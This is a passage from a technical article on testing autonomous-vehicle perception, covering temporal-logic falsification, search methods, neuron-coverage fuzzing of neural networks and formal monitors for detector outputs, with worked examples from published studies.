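| 48 km/h | 1.1 m | 2 km/h (0.56 m/s) | 1.1 | 0.56 |

With speed in km/h, the two runs score the same, even though the second almost broke the speed limit, because the minimum is the distance margin both times. The score therefore does not guide the search towards the second run or slightly faster ones. With speed in metres per second, the second run scores lower, so the score can guide the search towards it. The requirement and the car's behaviour are the same in both cases, so the choice of units alone has changed the direction of the search.

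A tester can reduce the problem by dividing each margin by the range of its quantity, but the minimum still ignores every term except the smallest. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) tested a different rule for "and". When both parts hold, with margins *x* and *y*, the combined value is 1/(1/*x* + 1/*y*), so a change in either margin changes the score. With speed in km/h, the slower run in the table scores 1.04 under this rule and the faster one 0.71.

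This rule also has a weakness. For "always", it combines the margins from every moment of the run, so a car that nearly hits a cone can score better than one that passes at a moderate distance, provided the first car is far enough from the cones for the rest of the run. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues found on a set of benchmarks that which rule worked better depended on both the system and the formula.

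### The search as a minimisation problem

Once every trace has a score, finding a violation becomes a problem of minimisation. If *x* is a test and *f*(*x*) the trace that the simulator produces from it, falsification looks for

min over *x* of ρ(φ, *f*(*x*), 0),

where the 0 means that the formula applies from the start of the run. The search can stop as soon as it finds a value below zero. If it continues, it looks for the most severe violation.

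*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a simple example without a camera. A simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and the tester controls the throttle and brake. Both can change at any instant, so to avoid having infinitely many quantities to vary, the tester sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three. The program interpolates between these settings, so each test is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, for a score of about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a score of about −0.2.

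That test is easy to guess, but it is much harder to guess which colour of parked car will confuse a neural network. The search can't calculate the answer either, because the simulator is a black box that provides no formula for the slope of the score, and the nested minima and maxima put kinks in the score. The search can only run a test and use its score to choose the next one.

### Three ways to choose the next test

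Simulated annealing is a random walk that tends to go downhill. Abbas and colleagues describe a version of it:

1. Simulate a starting test *x* and compute its robustness value.
2. Propose a new test *x*′, usually near *x*, and simulate it.
3. If *x*′ scores no higher than *x*, move to it.
4. If *x*′ scores higher, move to it anyway with probability e^(−β × increase), and otherwise stay at *x*.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

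Step 4 lets the walk leave a local minimum, a test that scores lower than all its neighbours but isn't the lowest overall. The parameter β controls how often this happens. If the current test scores 1.1 and the proposal 1.4, the walk accepts the proposal 74 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 5 per cent when β is 10. Classical annealing makes the walk less likely to accept higher-scoring proposals as it goes on. Abbas and colleagues instead adjust β so that the walk accepts about half of all proposals. In the long run, the walk visits low-scoring tests more often than high-scoring ones, but the theoretical guarantee needs far more simulations than anyone could run.

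The cross-entropy method adjusts the probabilities it uses to draw tests. In *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) introduce it as a way to learn a better distribution when uniform random inputs are a poor choice. VerifAI's version divides the range of each feature into equal buckets. Suppose the disabled car can stand anywhere along 20 metres of road, divided into four buckets that each start with a probability of 25 per cent. In the textbook form of the method, the program draws 100 tests, simulates them and keeps the ten with the lowest scores. If six of those ten lie in the third bucket, the program raises that bucket's probability towards 60 per cent, lowers the others and draws again.

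Each bucket covers a single feature, so the method can miss failures that depend on a combination of features. If the car fails with an orange obstacle nearby and with a blue one far away, but not the other way round, both colours and both distances appear equally often among the worst runs, so the probabilities don't reveal the pattern.

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score, usually a Gaussian process. For each untried test, the model provides a predicted score and a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose the tester varies only the distance between the cones and the car behind them, and that distances of 2, 10 and 18 metres have scored +1.5, +0.4 and +1.2. The model predicts low scores near 10 metres, and its predictions are most uncertain between the tested distances. The program might therefore try 12 metres next, where the predicted score is low and the uncertainty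 is still fairly high. It then adds the result, refits the model and chooses again.

This method gets a lot of information from each simulation, which suits slow simulators, but it depends on nearby tests having similar scores. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues warn in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) that its performance can drop significantly with complex formulas, because combining many conditions can give nearby tests very different scores.

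Researchers disagree about which of these methods are active. The VerifAI paper and documentation differ only on simulated annealing. Elimelech and colleagues classify both annealing and cross-entropy as passive, and keep "active" for methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, that learn a model of how the score depends on the test. By the usual definition, all three methods are active. A reader comparing published results for "active" and "passive" search should check which methods each group contains.

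S-TaLiRo and Breach, two toolboxes for the engineering software Matlab, made falsification widely available. S-TaLiRo (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) takes a simulation model, a formula and the permitted inputs, and returns either a counterexample or the lowest-scoring trace it found. In the paper's demonstration, heaters had to keep ten rooms above set temperatures, and S-TaLiRo found starting temperatures and an input signal for which the score fell to −0.429. Breach works with signal temporal logic. It can also check formulas against recorded data and run ordinary random tests, according to Verimag, the French laboratory that hosts its web page.

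### Several requirements at once

A self-driving car must avoid collisions, obey traffic laws and keep its distance, but these requirements are not equally important. Joining them with "and" gives a single score, which has the problem of hidden terms described above. Viswanadha and colleagues extended VerifAI to score each requirement separately and to rank runs with a rulebook, a diagram in which an arrow from one requirement to another means the first matters more.

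Run A counts as a worse violation than run B if, for every requirement on which B scores lower, A scores lower on a more important one. Suppose avoiding collisions matters more than staying in lane. If A scores −0.5 on collisions and +0.3 on lane keeping, and B scores +0.2 and −1, then A is worse. If the rulebook doesn't rank the two requirements, neither run is worse, and the program keeps both.

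They combined this with a sampler that treats each bucket like a slot machine with unknown odds, a situation that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. For every bucket, the basic version of the sampler computes

share of runs with a counterexample + √(2 ln *t* / *T*),

where *t* is the number of tests so far and *T* is the number that fell in this bucket. It then draws the next test from the bucket with the highest total. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has had 50 tests and 20 counterexamples, and another has had 5 tests and none. The first gets 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and the second 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler goes to the second, which it hardly knows. With several requirements, it gives credit to a bucket only for runs that violated one of the worst combinations found so far. When a run violates a worse combination, the sampler discards the credit for the combinations that this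 one beats.

The car under test and several other vehicles drove towards a four-way intersection. Five requirements each specified that the car keep its centre at least 5 metres from the centre of a different vehicle. When the rulebook ranked these requirements, the search found violations of four with one simulation at a time and all five with five simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found violations of three and four, respectively. Viswanadha and colleagues then merged the five into one requirement, which was violated only if the car came too close to all five vehicles in the same run, and the cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample.

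The merged requirement joins its parts with "or", so its score is the largest of the five margins and reflects only the farthest vehicle. That explains why the search got so little guidance, but the comparison also changed the sampler, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rulebook. Ranking the requirements produced one extra violation out of five, which could be due to chance. The benefit of parallel simulation is clearer. In seven other scenarios, five parallel processes completed between 2.7 and 5 times as many simulations in the same half hour.

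### The orange car behind the cones

VerifAI's traffic-cone experiment applied falsification to a car with a neural network in the loop. The car began a lane change when the network's distance estimate fell below 15 metres. The formula covered only the car's distance from the cones and any overshoot during the lane change. Starting from a scene generated by Scenic, the falsifier searched for small changes to the objects' placement, the disabled car's colour, and the tested car's speed and reaction time that would cause a violation.

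This search produced the crash described earlier, in which the network detected the orange car instead of the cones and the lane change began too early. The formula contains nothing about colours, camera images or the network, yet the search for bad driving exposed a perception error that the tester had never described. This is the best argument for testing perception through a requirement on the whole car.

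The published paper and its preprint explain the crash differently, and this section follows the published paper. In the preprint, Dreossi and colleagues wrote that the network failed to detect cones in front of an orange car and that the lane change began too late, so the car hit the disabled vehicle. The difference matters because a network that misses cones may need a different repair from one that misclassifies something else as cones.

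The experiment shows that the method can work but not how well. Dreossi and colleagues write that active samplers found such scenes efficiently, but they don't report how many simulations the search took or how many random sampling would have needed. One crash with an orange car also doesn't prove that the colour caused it. To show that, the tester would have to repeat the same scene with cars of other colours.

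### When the score gives poor guidance

Critics object that the score often guides the search poorly, particularly with a neural network in the loop. The score may be flat in some regions. If a requirement depends on a yes-or-no output, such as whether the network reports a cone, its score has only two possible values and stays the same until the requirement is violated. Simulated annealing then accepts every proposal, because none scores higher than the last, and becomes a random walk.

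Elsewhere the score may jump. The cone controller acts differently when the estimate is 14.9 metres than when it is 15.1, and the estimate itself may change abruptly when the network switches from the cones to the car behind them. Fainekos and Pappas's guarantee does not rule out these jumps, because it applies to traces that resemble each other, and a slightly different shade of orange can produce an entirely different trace. If the failures lie in a small pocket surrounded by high scores, the search cannot use those scores to find it.

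The objection is sound, but it affects only the efficiency of the search. A violation is real however the search found it, and Lidén Eddeland and colleagues stress that changing the rule for computing the score never changes whether a formula is true. A poor score is a bigger problem when the search finds no violation, because the tester can't tell whether the car is safe or the score led the search to the wrong places.

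The wording of the formula also affects the score. For example, a rule may require the car to drive below 30 km/h within 15 metres of the cones and below 50 km/h otherwise. A tester can write this as "near and below 30, or not near and below 50", or as "if near, then below 30, and if not near, then below 50". The two formulas are true of the same runs, yet at 14 metres and 25 km/h the first scores 1 and the second scores 5. The 1 is the distance to the 15-metre boundary, and crossing that boundary at 25 km/h wouldn't violate the rule. A search guided by the first formula may therefore change the distance when it should change the speed.

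A formula can also require too little or too much. A car that stops 100 metres before the cones and never moves again satisfies any requirement to keep away from them, so the tester has to add a deadline for passing them. A requirement that no driver could meet leads to useless counterexamples. For example, if the falsifier may place an obstacle one metre in front of a moving car, it will soon find a crash that reveals nothing about the network.

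Few engineers have practice writing such formulas. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, note that temporal logic is not well established in industry. They wrote a program that translates requirements into temporal logic from Simulink, a diagram tool that test engineers already use. The most literal translation of "the engine speed stays below the limit for 10 seconds" contained a separate condition for each hundredth of a second and ran to more than 31,000 characters. Where a diagram contains a loop with no ready-made equivalent in the logic, the program treats the loop's output as another signal. If that signal can only be 0 or 1, the translation is logically correct, but the score is flat and cannot guide the search.

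## Fuzzing the perception network directly

Simulated drives are slow, and someone must first describe the environment or write the requirement. Many software-testing researchers therefore test the perception network without a car or simulator. They alter real camera images, run the network on each altered image and look for wrong outputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used this approach on a laptop and took about a second on average to generate an input that exposed an error.

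Graphics cards make the method faster still because they can process many images at once. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) altered and tested up to 199 images together. They report running up to 40 times as many tests per second as a fuzzer that handles one image at a time, and finding up to four times as many failures in the same period.

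Besides being fast, direct fuzzing starts from real camera images, which contain glare, worn paint and roadside clutter that no programmer had to draw. Testers can also begin as soon as the network exists, before anyone has built a controller for it.

### Counting active neurons

Software fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code, but this rule is useless for a neural network, which runs almost the same code for every image. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of the 15 networks they tested.

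They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that calculates one number from the outputs of earlier neurons, and it is active if that number exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. In the plain wording of *RobOT* (2021), a neuron is covered if at least one test activates it. Neuron coverage is then

number of neurons that at least one test activates / total number of neurons.

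Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a network of eight neurons. A photo of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. Suppose a photo of a face then activates four neurons, two of them new. Coverage rises to 7/8, or 87.5 per cent, and the fuzzer keeps the photo. If a third photo activates only neurons that are already covered, the fuzzer discards it.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. With a strict threshold, ten random road images covered less than 4 per cent of the neurons in each of the three steering networks that Pei and colleagues tested.

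### Networks that disagree

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, compares several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an image that all of them classify alike, as class *c*, and changes the image until one network gives a different answer. At each step it tries to increase

(sum of the other networks' confidence in *c*) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence in *c*) + λ₂ × (output of one inactive neuron).

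The first two terms push the chosen network's output away from the others', and the last raises coverage. The program calculates how each pixel affects the total and changes the image accordingly. To keep the images realistic, it can only lighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each steering network. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original photo but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The method needs at least two networks, and it cannot find an error that all of them make.

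### Fog, rain and three steering networks

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for a second network by using a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs for related inputs. The rule was that a little fog should hardly change the steering angle. The paper tested the networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition.

The program DeepTest can blur, rotate, shift, stretch or shear a photo, change its scale, brightness or contrast, and add fog or rain. It applies two random changes at a time and keeps the new image if it activates new neurons. It then changes that image further, favouring the kinds of change that have already activated new neurons. For part of one network, 100 original photos activated 46 per cent of the neurons, and adding 7,000 singly altered copies raised this to 75 per cent. The guided search reached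 88 per cent with 254 images.

Tian and colleagues report 6,339 errors across the three networks. They checked the images by hand and judged 130 of the reports to be false alarms. One network in fog produced 4,112 of the errors, so a single weakness may account for most of the total. The total also depends on how much deviation the tester allows. DeepTest reported an error when the squared deviation from the human driver's steering angle was more than five times the network's average on unaltered photos. The same tests give 39,690 errors with a factor of one and 3,464 with a factor of ten.

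The images were useful for repairing a network. Tian and colleagues retrained one with some of the foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

### The fuzzing loop

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, carried over the whole loop of a coverage-guided software fuzzer. In outline, it works like this:

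1. Start with a pool of valid inputs, such as real images.
2. Pick one from the pool.
3. Alter it at random, within set limits.
4. Run the network and record both its output and the activity of its neurons.
5. If the activity is new, add the altered input to the pool.
6. If the output is wrong, add the altered input to the list of failures.
7. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

Fuzzers differ mainly in how they pick inputs and in what they count as new. TensorFuzz favours inputs recently added to the pool. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer gives an image 10 points for activating a new neuron and 100 for causing a failure, and picks images in proportion to their points.

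TensorFuzz treats the outputs of a group of neurons, often just the last layer, as the coordinates of a point. Instead of using neuron coverage, it counts an input as new if its point is far enough from all earlier ones. Suppose the group has two neurons, the nearest earlier point is (1, 4) and the new input gives (4, 8). The distance is 5, so the fuzzer keeps the input if the tester has set the minimum to 3.

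Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search on networks that read handwritten digits. They deliberately wrote one network with a flawed calculation that could produce an invalid number. TensorFuzz triggered the fault in all ten runs, while random search failed to trigger it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. They also rounded another network's numbers from 32 bits to 16, as engineers do to make networks run on small devices. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for 70 per cent of the starting images it tried, TensorFuzz found an altered image on which they disagreed. Random search found no disagreements with the same number of alterations.

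These experiments are good evidence that feedback from inside a network can help a search. They also show that direct fuzzing is better suited than driving tests to finding rounding faults, since such a fault may affect very few images and a simulated car might never encounter one of them. But the experiments are not evidence for neuron coverage, because TensorFuzz used a different measure instead.

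### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Critics object that full neuron coverage is too easy to reach to show that a network has been tested thoroughly. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of digits covered nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. DeepXplore needed only 12 starting images and at most about 12 seconds to cover every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the steering networks. Some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate.

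Another weakness is that the measure counts each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues justify it with the example of a clown: a network might mistake a face with a red nose for a car, and ordinary tests rarely activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together. But a photo of an ordinary face covers the "nose" neuron, and one of a red car covers the "red" neuron. A clown photo then adds nothing to the coverage of either neuron, so a fuzzer guided by coverage alone could discard it.

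The most direct test is whether aiming for coverage finds more faults. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore three times on handwritten digits with the coverage term and three times without it:

| Run | Coverage without the term | Coverage with it | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

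Coverage rose slightly each time, and the number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues reply that a raw count is a poor measure, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. They point out that the images became 7 to 30 per cent more diverse. Their objection to raw counts is fair, but they measure diversity by the average pixel difference between an altered image and its original, and a larger difference doesn't show that the failures had more causes.

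There is better evidence that neuron coverage reflects what is in an image. In one digit classifier, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46. A varied set of tests will therefore usually cover more neurons than a repetitive one, even if the network classifies every image correctly.

Tian and colleagues also defended the measure by arguing that coverage changes with the steering angle. The correlation between the two was strong for one of their networks (0.78) but close to zero for the other two (−0.10 and −0.11). With so many images, even a correlation that small is statistically significant, but it is little use for guiding a search.

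Some researchers responded with finer measures. One such measure divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. If a neuron's range of 0 to 10 were divided into five sections, an output of 7 would cover only one of them. This makes full coverage harder to reach, but the measure still treats each neuron separately.

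Researchers still question the value of neuron coverage. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage cannot show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier work that questioned whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and found that the field assumes higher coverage makes finding errors more likely. They list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Neuron coverage is therefore a reasonable way to discard near-duplicates, but high coverage is not a reason to trust a network.

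### From pixel noise to meaningful changes

Random changes to pixels can also cause failures that may never occur on a road. If a network misreads a sign after someone adds faint noise, it may be vulnerable to attack, but testers learn little about how it handles an unfamiliar junction.

One solution is to check that each altered image still has its original meaning. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) trains a network to produce slightly changed copies of images. A second network extracts high-level features from the original and the copy, and their cosine similarity must be above 0.9. Retraining one classifier with the resulting images raised its accuracy from 86.72 to 97.25 per cent. However, the copies still show the same scenes as the originals.

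To create a new scene, the tester has to change the objects in an existing one. For example, a program can cut a cyclist out of one labelled photo and paste it into another. The tester then knows what the network should detect, but the cyclist must be on the road and the right size for its distance from the camera. In a lidar scan, the program must also delete the points behind the cyclist, because a laser beam stops at the first solid surface it hits.

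*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) changes meaningful features and uses an explanation method to choose them. This method produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. For handwritten digits, XMutant represents each digit as a set of curves with movable control points. It favours control points near the hot areas of the map, and moves the chosen point towards the centre of the heat around it. It then redraws the digit and tests the network again.

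Chen and colleagues compared XMutant on nearly 2,000 digits with DeepJanus, which moves control points at random. After 200 changes per digit, the best version of XMutant had made the classifier fail on 77 per cent of the digits, against 15 per cent for DeepJanus. After 1,000 changes, the figures were 99 and 70 per cent, so the guidance mattered more when fewer changes were allowed.

Some of these failures probably came from the test inputs rather than the classifier. Ten people who looked at a sample of the misclassified digits from XMutant could read about 90 per cent of them as digits, but only about 70 per cent as the intended digit. In the other 30 per cent, the change may have altered the digit itself, for example by making a 3 look like an 8. DeepJanus had lower percentages on both measures.

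XMutant also tested a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator, where the control points set the shape of the road. It found the sections where the heat map changed most from one camera frame to the next, and bent the road there. After 15 changes, its best version had found a shape that made the car leave the road for 95 per cent of the 55 starting roads, compared with 65 per cent for DeepJanus, which reached 84 per cent after 30 changes. Using the heat map to choose the direction of the bend made little difference, since bending the road in a random direction also reached 95 per cent in the end. Used this way, the method loses much of its original advantage, because it needs a simulator and somebody has to decide what shapes a road may take.

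### Fuzzing with questions

Some newer robots use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and return a text answer. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes these models by varying the question. It lists 24 skills, such as counting or judging relative position, and eight ways to make a question harder, such as adding a negation or combining several conditions.

A small model writes several questions about the same image and skill, and the model under test answers them. GPT-4o marks the answers, and human judges take over when its marks are inconsistent or uncertain. The program then pairs each question that was answered wrongly with one that was answered correctly or cannot be answered from the image, and trains the small model to prefer the first kind. After four rounds, the accuracy of the model under test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had fallen from 86.58 to 65.53 per cent.

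Xu and colleagues tested five other models on the final question writer's questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 67.45 to 83.86 per cent, while people answered every question correctly. It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the training without those models' scores on ordinary questions. Further training made the questions harder for the original target but no harder, and sometimes easier, for other models. Most of the models are old, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems.

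Accuracy dropped sharply when there were more than five objects to count, which could matter for a robot in a crowd. Models could also change their answer when a question's wording changed from "closer to you" to "closer to the camera". One question asked how many cars there would be if someone added 20 more, and a wrong answer may reflect poor arithmetic rather than poor vision.

### What an environment model adds

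Mutation starts from the images the tester already has and doesn't require anyone to specify which situations the tests should represent or how common each one is. This saves work at the start but limits what the results can show. DeepTest's 6,339 errors do not give a failure rate for driving, because nobody specified how often fog of that density occurs, and the program chose some of the images by whether they activated new neurons.

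An environment model supplies this information even for tests on single images, such as Fremont and colleagues' comparison of rainy midnights with sunny noons. The model also allows changes that a photo does not. A program can easily add fog to a photo of cones 12 metres away, but to show the same cones from 15 metres away and slightly to the left, it would have to invent everything that the original view hid.

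However, photos can contain things that nobody thought to put in a model, such as dirt on the lens. Because each test takes little compute, a tester can also fuzz the network again after every round of retraining and run the simulator only on versions that pass.

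## How a test recognises a perception error

A fuzzer that alters photos and a falsifier that drives a simulated car both need a monitor that detects the network's errors. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write one for perception itself. Dreossi and colleagues consider a formal specification of perception close to impossible, so they place their requirements on the whole vehicle. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that engineers need at least a partial specification.

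For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, a year after the collision that VerifAI recreates. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system kept changing the class it assigned, so the car could not predict the pedestrian's path. The simple rule "an object keeps its class" would have flagged this fault if it had appeared in a test.

### Why pixels resist a formula

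Temporal logic specifies when a statement must be true, but something else has to determine whether it is true at a given moment. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, where a labelling function maps each state of the system to the basic statements that are true in it. This function only has to read one number to evaluate "the speed is below 50", but it would have to be a perfect pedestrian detector to evaluate "there is a pedestrian ahead".

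It is hard to write a formula that determines from pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian. A pedestrian in a black coat at night and one in a yellow raincoat at noon may have no pixel values in common, and moving either of them slightly to one side changes thousands of values without changing the correct answer. No formula over a single image could always be right, because a life-size photo of a pedestrian on the back of a bus can produce the same pixels as a real one. Testers therefore get the correct answer from another source, or they check a weaker property than correctness.

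### Taking the answer from the simulator

A simulator draws each image from a list of objects, so the true answer is known before the network runs. VerifAI's documentation includes a monitor that only compares the true label with the predicted one. In one of Dreossi and colleagues' experiments, the falsifier found a rendered road scene with two cars where the network detected only one.

The tester still has to decide which objects the network should find. A pedestrian behind a parked van is on the simulator's list, but no camera could see that person. Hekmatnejad and colleagues raise the same question about contracts between carmakers and their suppliers, asking whether a classifier should recognise every object within lidar range or every object above a certain size in pixels. They point out that any behaviour is acceptable if this question is left unanswered.

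Numerical outputs also need a tolerance. If the cones are 12 metres away and the network estimates 12.8, whether that counts as an error depends on how the controller uses the estimate. Real photos don't come with a list of the objects in them, so somebody has to label them by hand or find a check that works without labels.

### Comparing two related images

A metamorphic relation, such as DeepTest's rule about fog, is a check of this kind. If *N* is the network, *T* a change to the image *x*, and *S* the change that *T* should cause in the output, the relation is

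*N*(*T*(*x*)) = *S*(*N*(*x*)).

For light fog, *S* is "no change". For a mirrored photo 1,000 pixels wide, *S* moves a box from pixels 200–300 to pixels 700–800. In a simulator, the tester can move the cones a metre further away and require the distance estimate to rise by about a metre. If the relation is right, a clear mismatch means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

This approach is weak because it compares the network only with itself. If a network estimates 14 metres for cones 12 metres away and 15 metres for cones 13 metres away, it passes the last test although it is wrong by two metres both times. The relation can also be false for some images. A mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, and in thick enough fog a network should stop reporting a car that has disappeared from view. The number of reported errors also depends heavily on the tolerance, as it did for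 DeepTest.

### Rules about detections

Video makes another check possible, because people and cars don't vanish or turn into something else within a tenth of a second. For each frame, a detector and a tracker together list the objects, giving each one a class, a confidence, a bounding box and an identity number that should stay the same across frames. The check can then be written as a rule about these lists instead of the pixels.

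Ordinary signal temporal logic works with a fixed set of signals, so it can't handle an arbitrary number of objects per frame, as Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues note in *PerceMon* (2021). Timed quality temporal logic, which dates from 2018, adds the phrases "for every object" and "there is an object". It can also store an object from one frame and compare it with objects in later frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' spatio-temporal perception logic adds the areas that bounding boxes cover, so a rule can require two boxes to overlap or every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point.

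In simplified form, their rule that an object must not change class is:

always ∀*a*. always ∀*b*. (number(*b*) = number(*a*) → class(*b*) = class(*a*))

The first "always ∀*a*" goes through each object in each frame and stores its number and class. The second goes through that frame and all later ones, and requires every object with the same number to have the stored class. The full version also allows the system one second to assign a class to a new object.

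### Five frames from a real street

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied their rules to a short piece of video from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made from a car in and around Karlsruhe. SqueezeDet, the car detector from the Scenic experiments, supplied the detections, and the researchers added the identity numbers by hand. These are the entries for object 2 in the first five frames:

| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
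|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479, 690 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493, 699 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511, 724 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493, 705 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551, 658 |

Starting from frame 0, the monitor stores "cyclist" as the class of object 2. The class still matches in frame 1 but not in frame 2, and a single mismatch makes the whole formula false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a looser rule when this is too strict, such as requiring the right class in at least four of five frames. Object 2 also fails that rule, because it is labelled a cyclist in only three.

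The two changes to "pedestrian" probably have different causes. In frame 2 the box has hardly moved, so the network seems to have given the same object a new class. In frame 4 the box is half as wide as before and almost coincides with the box that object 3, a pedestrian, had in frame 3 (541 to 649), so the number 2 apparently now refers to a different detection. The formula is false in both cases, but an engineer would have to fix the classifier in the first and the numbering in the second.

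Wrong object numbers can also cause false alarms. Another rule requires every new object to appear in the next two frames as well. Frame 0 contains pedestrian 4, whose box runs from 861 to 954, and frame 1 has no object 4, so the rule is violated. But frame 1 does contain a pedestrian numbered 3, whose box runs from 877 to 972. The network very likely detected the same person both times.

A tester can do without object numbers by treating overlapping boxes in neighbouring frames as the same object, though this makes the formulas longer. Overlap can also be used to check the numbers. Balakrishnan and colleagues require at least 30 per cent of each object's box to overlap with the box it had one frame earlier. In the KITTI frames, object 3 is always a pedestrian, so it satisfies the rule about classes, but its box jumps 370 pixels to the left between frames 2 and 3. The two boxes don't overlap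 at all, so the overlap rule catches the error. It would miss the switch in object 2, because the small box in frame 4 lies entirely inside the large one from frame 3, which makes the overlap 100 per cent.

### What the rules found in driving data

The main result on real data came from checking KITTI's labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule that if a confidently detected object disappears away from the edges of the picture, another object must have covered it. They used this rule to check where the labels describe an object as "largely occluded", and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. The monitor checked one sequence of 390 images in less than two seconds and flagged three frames. In each, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" in the previous frame to "largely occluded".

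Researchers treat such labels as the true answers when they train and score networks, so hand-labelled data is not a perfect monitor either. It is unclear how large the problem is, because Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe only that one sequence in detail, and three frames out of 390 is not many.

The rules can also expose an object that the labels or the network missed. In two consecutive frames from nuScenes, another public data set, a car is visible to the camera, but it has a label only in the second frame because the lidar returned no points from it in the first. This violates a rule that any car driving towards the test vehicle must already have existed in the previous frame. The check does not require the true answer, but it works only because the car is labelled in the second frame, so it cannot expose a car that a network never reports.

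Rules about detections are useful for finding errors, but their most serious weakness is that satisfying them is little evidence that the detections are right. A detector that reports nothing satisfies every rule of the form "for every detected object", and one that always calls cyclists pedestrians satisfies a rule that an object's class must not change. Even an ordinary detector can satisfy a rule without being tested by it. For example, one rule covers pedestrians detected with a confidence above 0.8, and the KITTI frames satisfy it only because they contain no pedestrian detected with that confidence.

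Some of the rules are also slow to check. The rule about covered objects compares up to three objects at once, so doubling the number of objects in a frame can multiply the work by eight. For 25 frames, the check took 2.4 seconds with 20 objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40. Simpler rules are fast enough to check while the car drives. Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored a detector and a tracker in the CARLA simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset. With ten objects in view, each of their two rules took less than a millisecond per frame. They measured only speed, not how many perception errors the rules would catch.

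### Measuring likeness to a picture

All of these rules need a detector that already has a class for whatever the tester wants to mention, but a robot's detector may have no class for "the gripper is holding the cup". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) proposes using example pictures instead. An encoder, a neural network trained in advance, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. The tester supplies one or more pictures of the condition, and the condition counts as true whenever the current image's embedding is within a chosen distance of the nearest example's embedding.

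These conditions can replace "speed below 50" in a temporal formula, and they also have robustness values. In the paper's example, the gripper must always stay empty, and the threshold is 0.409. In four successive frames, the distances to the example pictures are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting them from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02. The robustness of an "always" formula is the smallest margin, which is negative here, so the requirement is violated in the fourth frame, where the gripper has grasped an object.

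The threshold has no natural value, so the tester has to derive it from labelled runs. In one method, the tester takes from each run the largest distance at which the condition was actually true. With 40 runs and an accepted error of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these 40 distances. In a new run, the monitor then has at least a 90 per cent chance of recognising the condition at every moment when it is true.

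This guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same source as the labelled ones. A falsifier breaks that assumption because it searches for unusual runs. A generous threshold is cautious only if the condition is a danger to avoid. If the condition must always hold, as with the empty gripper, it hides violations.

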